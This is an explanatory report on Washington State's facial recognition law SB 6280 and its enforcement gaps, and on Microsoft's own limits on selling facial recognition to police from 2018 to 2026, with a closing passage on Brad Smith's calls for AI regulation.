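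Inslee wrote that the task force's purpose was "very important" but that the legislature had not funded it in the budget. The Ruckelshaus Center, a policy centre run by the state's two largest universities, would have set up the task force, and Inslee suggested that it prepare an assessment first. GeekWire reported on the day of the signing that the law established the task force, but that provision was only in the bill as the legislature passed it.

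Smith believed that no state or nation had passed a law before specifically to regulate facial recognition while allowing its use. He wrote that earlier debates had stalled over whether to ban the technology, and that legislators had made progress by asking how it should be used. He also thanked Entenman and Nguyen, and mentioned that Nguyen worked for Microsoft.

The ACLU of Washington, which still wanted a moratorium, thought this was backwards. In its *ACLU-WA Statement on Insufficient Facial Recognition Regulations (SB 6280) Becoming Law*, Jennifer Lee, who ran its technology project, said the group was "extremely disappointed", particularly about the veto. The organisation later wrote that the veto had removed "any semblance of community oversight". That slightly overstates the effect, since the task force could only have made recommendations and the three community meetings remained.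 But each meeting covers only one agency's plans, and that agency runs it.

The ACLU of Washington's best objection was about enforcement. The chapter sets no penalty, gives nobody a right to sue under it and puts no official in charge of compliance. A judge can refuse a warrant, and a defence lawyer can challenge a match in court, but a person whom an agency wrongly scans and never charges has no remedy under it. The ACLU also complained that agencies could use the technology while writing their accountability reports. That is true of many existing systems, but not of new ones, for which the report has to come first.

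An agency with a system under contract on 1 July 2021 could postpone the notice and the report until it renewed or extended the contract. The law exempted such agencies only from the section on notices and reports, so the warrant rule and human review applied from the first day. The Security Industry Association's guide overstates the exemption, saying that these agencies do not have to comply with any of the law's mandates until they renew or extend the contract. *New Regulations for the Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, by MRSC, a nonprofit that advises local governments in the state, mentions a delay only for the study, until the contract expires.

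The other exemptions cover the Department of Licensing's checks on driving licences, systems that federal rules require, and identity checks on travellers at airports and seaports in association with a federal agency. The federal and travel exemptions are carelessly drafted. They exempt any *agency* that uses facial recognition in these ways, when the legislature presumably meant to exempt only the particular use. Under a literal reading, a port that helped to check passengers' faces at the gate could ignore the law everywhere else on its property.

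### Use since July 2021

There is very little evidence of agencies going through the process. Searches found only one notice of intent, *Notice of Intent to explore biometric capabilities to benefit Washington residents* (Kehoe, 2023). William Kehoe directed Washington Technology Solutions (WaTech), the state's technology agency, which was planning a new way for residents to log in to state services. He wrote that the login system might include optional facial recognition or voiceprints, and that WaTech would follow chapter 43.386 if it chose facial recognition. The system would use it to verify residents' identities, which worries critics much less than police searches do.

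The Technology Services Board must post the notices and reports that state agencies send it. WaTech's web page for these filings has a heading for notices of intent but none for accountability reports. Searches for accountability reports from other state agencies, city police forces and the Pierce County sheriff also found none. Local agencies file with their own councils, and the law creates no statewide register, so some reports may be on websites that are hard to find.

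One explanation is that few agencies use the technology. The Stranger reported that Seattle's police chief, Adrian Diaz, wrote in 2020 that his department had no interest in acquiring it, although the city was investigating whether an officer had downloaded software from Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police. Other agencies did have systems. Atlas of Surveillance's *Pierce County Police Department*, an entry in a public database of police technology, records facial recognition software from the vendor Idemia since 2008, at $6,500 a year. The database also lists an undated programme at Washington State University's police department.

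Neither entry proves a violation, because the agencies may have stopped using the software or may still be on a contract from before July 2021. But before the law passed, the ACLU of Washington had counted dozens of police agencies with access to some form of facial recognition, and it would be surprising if all of them had given it up or kept the same contract for five years.

Warrant records might settle part of the question. Every January, judges must tell the administrator for the courts which surveillance warrants they granted or refused, and agencies must give their councils a demographic summary of the people named in their applications. Smith described these as public reports, but the chapter does not require anyone to publish them. The searches did not cover the judges' reports, court cases or state audits, so it is unclear how often police have asked for a warrant and whether a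 defendant has used the law to challenge a match.

The legislature had not amended the chapter by September 2023. FindLaw's *Disclosure to criminal defendants* shows that the duty to report on warrants was still in the code in January 2025. The searches did not cover amendments made in 2025 or 2026.

### Local bans and searches without faces

King County, which includes Seattle, banned its agencies, including the sheriff's office, from acquiring or using facial recognition. The county council passed the ban 9–0 on 1 June 2021, a month before the state law took effect. Jeanne Kohl-Welles, a council member, cited misidentification, bias and the erosion of civil liberties, according to the Kent Reporter's *King County Council approves facial recognition technology ban*. The county said it was the first in the country to pass such a ban, Smart Cities Dive reported.

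The ban had limited practical effect. Biometric Update's *Washington county restricts facial recognition use by sheriff, country offices* noted that the sheriff's office had already said it did not use the technology, and that the ban did not bind cities within the county. The ban also did not cover private companies, and it made an exception for complying with a federal law on missing children. But it showed that local governments could still set their own rules, since nothing in SB 6280 prevents a county or city from being stricter. Bellingham and Kirkland have since adopted rules of their own, and Bellingham requires officials to log and publish any facial recognition information they receive by accident.

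Seattle's police can now search video in a way that SB 6280 does not cover. Their real-time crime centre uses Axon's Fusus software, which a police captain said does not use facial recognition or other biometric tools. The software can search video for descriptions such as "red shirt", according to GeekWire's *It's a game changer*. A detective who followed a burglar through archived footage by his clothes would not need a warrant under SB 6280, although she might learn as much about where he went as she would with facial recognition. In November 2026 an audit by New York University's law school recommended that Seattle's police get a warrant before using the city's surveillance network to track a person's past movements. The audit also called for fixes to AI searches that the system had not logged, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video*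 (2026).

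## Limits Microsoft set on its own sales

While Smith was asking legislatures for rules, he also said how Microsoft would behave without them. The company wanted its six principles of December 2018 in operation by the end of March 2019. How much each one commits anybody to depends mostly on its verb, in the wording Microsoft published:

| Principle | What Microsoft promised | Force |
|---|---|---|
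| Fairness | To work towards technology that "strives to treat all people fairly" | Binds Microsoft, loosely |
| Transparency | To document and explain what the technology can and cannot do | Binds Microsoft |
| Non-discrimination | To prohibit unlawful discrimination in its terms of service | Binds customers |
| Accountability | To "encourage and help" customers to keep human control over consequential uses | Encouragement only |
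| Notice and consent | To "encourage" private customers to give notice and obtain consent | Encouragement only |
| Lawful surveillance | To "advocate" safeguards on police surveillance, and not to deploy the technology where Microsoft believes it would put democratic freedoms at risk | The first half is advocacy; the second binds Microsoft |

The one rule for customers, a ban on unlawful discrimination, adds little because the law already forbids it. The rule lets Microsoft act against a customer without waiting for a court, but it would prohibit very little in a country whose laws permit discrimination.

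Smith wanted the law to require notices in shops and human review of consequential decisions. Microsoft could have required both in its contracts but chose to encourage them instead. His argument about a race to the bottom explains the choice, since a shop that disliked the terms could buy from another company. But Microsoft was willing to lose sales over human rights, so it could presumably have risked losing a few by requiring notices.

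### Two refusals and a prison

In April 2019 Smith described three Microsoft decisions at a Stanford University conference, according to *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software*, a Reuters report published by Voice of America. In one, Microsoft turned down a California law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition in its officers' cars and body cameras to check everyone they stopped against a database of suspects. The software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men, and the company concluded that officers would hold innocent women and members of minorities for questioning more often than other people.

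John Frank, a Microsoft vice-president, later gave a more technical reason for what appears to be the same refusal. In March 2020, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins list of companies banning facial recognition sales to US police*, he said that body cameras take poor pictures, often in bad light, so the error rate would be high. He did not rule out police sales where the light and the cameras were good.

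Microsoft also declined to put facial recognition on cameras covering the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated as not free. Smith said it would have suppressed freedom of assembly there. Better cameras and training data might resolve both of the concerns Microsoft raised in the California case, but they would not resolve this one. The ACLU of Washington had been making a similar argument about American cities. Microsoft evidently accepted the argument for an authoritarian capital but thought legal safeguards would be enough in the United States.

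Microsoft did accept a sale to an American prison, because the setting was limited and the system would make the prison safer. Facial recognition is presumably also easier in a prison, where the gallery of faces is small and there are few strangers. But prisoners cannot leave to avoid the system, and Microsoft's principle on notice and consent covered only private-sector customers.

Outsiders cannot check these decisions. Microsoft would not name the customers it had turned down. The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* reports that an internal committee reviewed sales and that the company declined to publish its criteria.

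### June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police violence and racism spread across the United States and abroad. Under pressure from the protests, three large facial recognition vendors changed their policies within four days in June.

IBM acted first, on Monday 8 June, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. He called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use the technology. On Wednesday Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its product, Rekognition, and said it hoped this would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had meanwhile called on Microsoft to speak up.

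On Thursday 11 June 2020, Smith said in a live interview with the Washington Post that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights". He said the company would also consider new factors when reviewing other uses of the technology. He praised IBM and Amazon but warned that if every responsible company left the market to vendors with fewer scruples, Black Americans would be no safer. *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police* (Bekker, 2020) includes a long extract from the interview.

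### What the pledge covered

Smith said in the same interview that Microsoft was not selling facial recognition to any US police department. The pledge therefore prevented future sales, but Microsoft lost no existing police customers. Amazon had more to give up, because police were known to use Rekognition. Still, the pledge changed Microsoft's policy, because three months earlier Frank had not ruled out selling to police forces with good cameras.

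The pledge would end when there was a national law that Microsoft judged to be sufficiently "grounded in human rights". A state law was not enough, so police in Washington State still could not buy the product from Microsoft, even though the company had lobbied for the state's SB 6280 and Smith had praised it as a breakthrough ten weeks earlier.

The pledge also did not mention federal agencies such as the FBI and ICE. This was a large omission, because Microsoft's troubles over facial recognition had begun partly with ICE.

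The Electronic Frontier Foundation called the announcement a good step and asked Microsoft to make it permanent. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, welcomed the companies' action "as little and as late as it may be". He also told Microsoft to stop promoting state bills that would legitimise police use of facial recognition (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). Smith could answer that the pledge and the bills had the same aim, since he wanted police to have the technology only under legal rules. But Cagle was right that the bills mattered more, because SB 6280 let agencies buy from any vendor, while the pledge restrained only Microsoft.

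### The DEA emails

Six days after the pledge, the ACLU released emails between Microsoft and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a federal police agency. It had obtained them by suing for public records. The emails date from September 2017 to December 2018, and Smith published both of his posts calling for regulation during that period.

In September 2017 the DEA's chief technology officer invited a Microsoft team to discuss possible uses of its services. Microsoft was then deciding which services to move to its government cloud, which was already approved for sensitive police material. In November, DEA staff visited Microsoft's office in Reston, Virginia, for a demonstration of translation, transcription and facial recognition. A Microsoft employee followed up with a summary that included "develop a face database" and asked about the next step towards a prototype. BuzzFeed News published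 these details. In November 2018, four months after Smith's first post and a few weeks before his second, another Microsoft specialist asked the agency for a meeting.

The ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System* reports that Microsoft trained DEA staff on the technology and that the agency ran a pilot, but BuzzFeed News found it unclear whether anyone had built a prototype. By November 2018 the DEA had apparently not bought the product, in part because it worried about the criticism the FBI faced for using facial recognition.

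The emails weaken the impression Smith gave of a careful vendor holding back until there was a law. In the one federal negotiation for which emails are public, the customer was the one worried about criticism, while Microsoft kept asking for the next meeting. None of this contradicts Smith's public statements. He had asked for rules on government use but had never promised not to sell to federal police, and most of the emails predate the six principles.

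According to the ACLU, Microsoft would not say whether the pledge covered agencies like the DEA. The company also gave BuzzFeed News no immediate comment on whether it was supplying facial recognition to federal law enforcement. The day before the emails came out, Nadella had told a conference of computer vision researchers that he shared Smith's worry about responsible companies leaving the market, GeekWire reported.

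### Microsoft's work with New York police

On 30 June 2020, eighteen civil rights and campaign groups wrote to Microsoft about a different product, the New York City Police Department's Domain Awareness System. Microsoft had helped to provide the system since 2012. It combines data from licence-plate readers, video cameras and other sources. The groups called it the backbone of the department's surveillance of communities of color, and put that year's spending on the project at $31.4 million. They wrote that Microsoft had "sought public accolades" for giving up police sales of facial recognition when it had "never profited from that technology to begin with". Microsoft declined to comment for *Civil rights groups urge Microsoft to end NYPD partnership* (Vanian, 2020).

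The groups slightly overstated what they could know about past profits, because Smith had spoken only of current sales and Microsoft would not disclose whether it had ever had police customers. Their main point holds, because plate readers and cameras can reveal where someone has been without recognising a face, so Microsoft could keep to the exact terms of its pledge and still earn money from police surveillance.

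### Whether rivals kept supplying police

If Smith's argument about competition was right, police should have kept buying facial recognition from less careful vendors. They did keep using the technology. Ban the Scan, a New York campaign, lists an April 2026 ACLU article on more than a dozen wrongful arrests caused by police reliance on it. The ACLU sued over two wrongful arrests in 2026, one in Maryland and one in Florida, according to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026).

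Federal agencies also found other suppliers. BuzzFeed News found that by February 2020, more than 20 people associated with the DEA had run about 2,000 searches with Clearview AI. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists reported contracts between Clearview and ICE. Federal immigration agents now scan faces with the Mobile Fortify app, which draws on government databases of more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

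As Smith had said in 2018, one company's refusal does not stop police from getting facial recognition. There is much less evidence for the rest of his argument, that careful vendors lose business to careless ones. Microsoft had no police sales in 2020 that a rival could have taken over. Clearview also sells a different product, which searches billions of photographs the company has scraped from social media, whereas Microsoft's customers supply their own photographs. Better evidence would be a police force that bought from another vendor after Microsoft turned it down. The California agency is the obvious candidate, but Smith never named it.

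### From a pledge to a contract term

From June 2022, new customers had to apply before they could use Microsoft's software to identify or verify people, and existing customers had a year to get approval, according to Microsoft. The company also began withdrawing tools that guess emotion, age and gender from a face, the last of which *Gender Shades* had tested. Fortune (2022) reported that Microsoft would still use the technology in accessibility products such as Seeing AI, which describes objects to people with visual impairments.

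In May 2024 Microsoft extended the police rule to its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's language models. The new terms barred facial recognition "by or for" US police departments. They also barred police anywhere in the world from using it in real time on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings, Quartz reported. The second rule covers body and dashboard cameras, so it made the California refusal a global policy. The change for US police was smaller than it looked, because the earlier terms had already banned every customer from using the service to identify people by their faces, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

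A single code of conduct has covered all of Microsoft's business AI services since 2025. The April 2025 version requires customers to have appropriate human oversight when making consequential decisions about people, which Microsoft had only encouraged in 2018. It also prohibits ongoing surveillance of a person without their valid consent, a stricter condition than the court order Smith had proposed for police.

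On police sales, though, the 2025 code is narrower than the company's earlier wording. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* had excluded any "police department in the United States", while the 2025 code excludes a "state or local police department". The old phrase arguably covered a federal force such as the US Capitol Police, but the new one does not. In June 2020, Microsoft would not say whether its ban extended to federal agencies. The 2025 code makes clear that it does not, though the change may only have spelled out what the company had always meant.

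The pledge still stood in June 2026. Microsoft repeats it in the documentation for its face software, and anyone who sets up the service must agree that it will not be used by or for a US police department. The promise is firmer than it was in 2020 because it now binds contractors and other customers who might act for the police. But the condition for ending it has become vaguer, since Smith had asked for a national law and the documentation refers only to "strong regulation, grounded in human rights".

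The same document lists the government uses Microsoft will approve. Officials may use the software to help prosecute or defend a suspect whom police have already caught, if the courts are independent and the suspect is not a minor. They may also use it in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, or to look for missing people and victims of crime. The list does not include ordinary searches for suspects still at large. A federal agency that kept to these terms could therefore do much less with Microsoft's software than SB 6280 allows Washington State police to do with another company's.

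Outsiders cannot easily tell whether agencies keep to Microsoft's limits. Windows Central reported that files leaked in early 2026 indicate that ICE uses Azure AI Video Indexer and Azure Vision, which can detect faces, among other things, in images and video. Detecting that a picture contains a face is different from recognising whose it is, and the files do not establish that ICE used Microsoft's software for recognition. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company supplied ICE with productivity and collaboration tools, that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and that it did not believe ICE was engaged in any. Reuters reported in *Microsoft says it does not 'think' US ICE uses firm's tech* (2026) that the company asked Congress, the executive and the courts to draw "clear legal lines".

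A few months earlier, Microsoft had acted without waiting for the law to set limits. In September 2025 Smith announced that it had disabled some services to Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the Israeli government was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The evidence in that case was more specific than the leaked ICE files, which may explain why Microsoft responded differently. But Microsoft was still deciding which government uses of its products were acceptable, and Smith had argued in 2018 that elected governments should make that decision.

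### Congress

Smith's condition remains unmet because Congress has passed no national law governing police use of facial recognition. The bills before it would mostly forbid the technology. In February 2026, Democrats introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would stop immigration officers from acquiring or using facial recognition. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that endorsed the bill, said ICE gives people no chance to opt out of its scans and keeps the data for 15 years.

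On 25 September 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a broader bill, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the bill would bar federal agencies from using the technology without explicit authorisation from Congress. Mills reports that states would have to pass matching bans to receive certain federal grants. This is close to what the ACLU asked for in 2018. If the bill passed, it would be a national law on facial recognition that left Microsoft with very few police departments to sell to.

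### The same request for AI

In May 2023 Smith made a similar request about AI in general, asking the US government to require emergency brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure and to license the most capable models. By July 2026 he was complaining of "regulation without transparent or complete rules", after the Commerce Department had used export controls to pull two Anthropic models from the market. According to Stan (2026), in *Brad Smith*, he thought the government was right to act on the risk from one of them but had used the wrong tool. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House that September, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Smith told the BBC in October that voluntary pledges were no longer enough. *Microsoft’s Brad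 Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted an emergency brake, a legal duty to tell victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems, and government approval of the most advanced models before release. Such approval goes well beyond anything he sought for facial recognition, where he had proposed no minimum standard.
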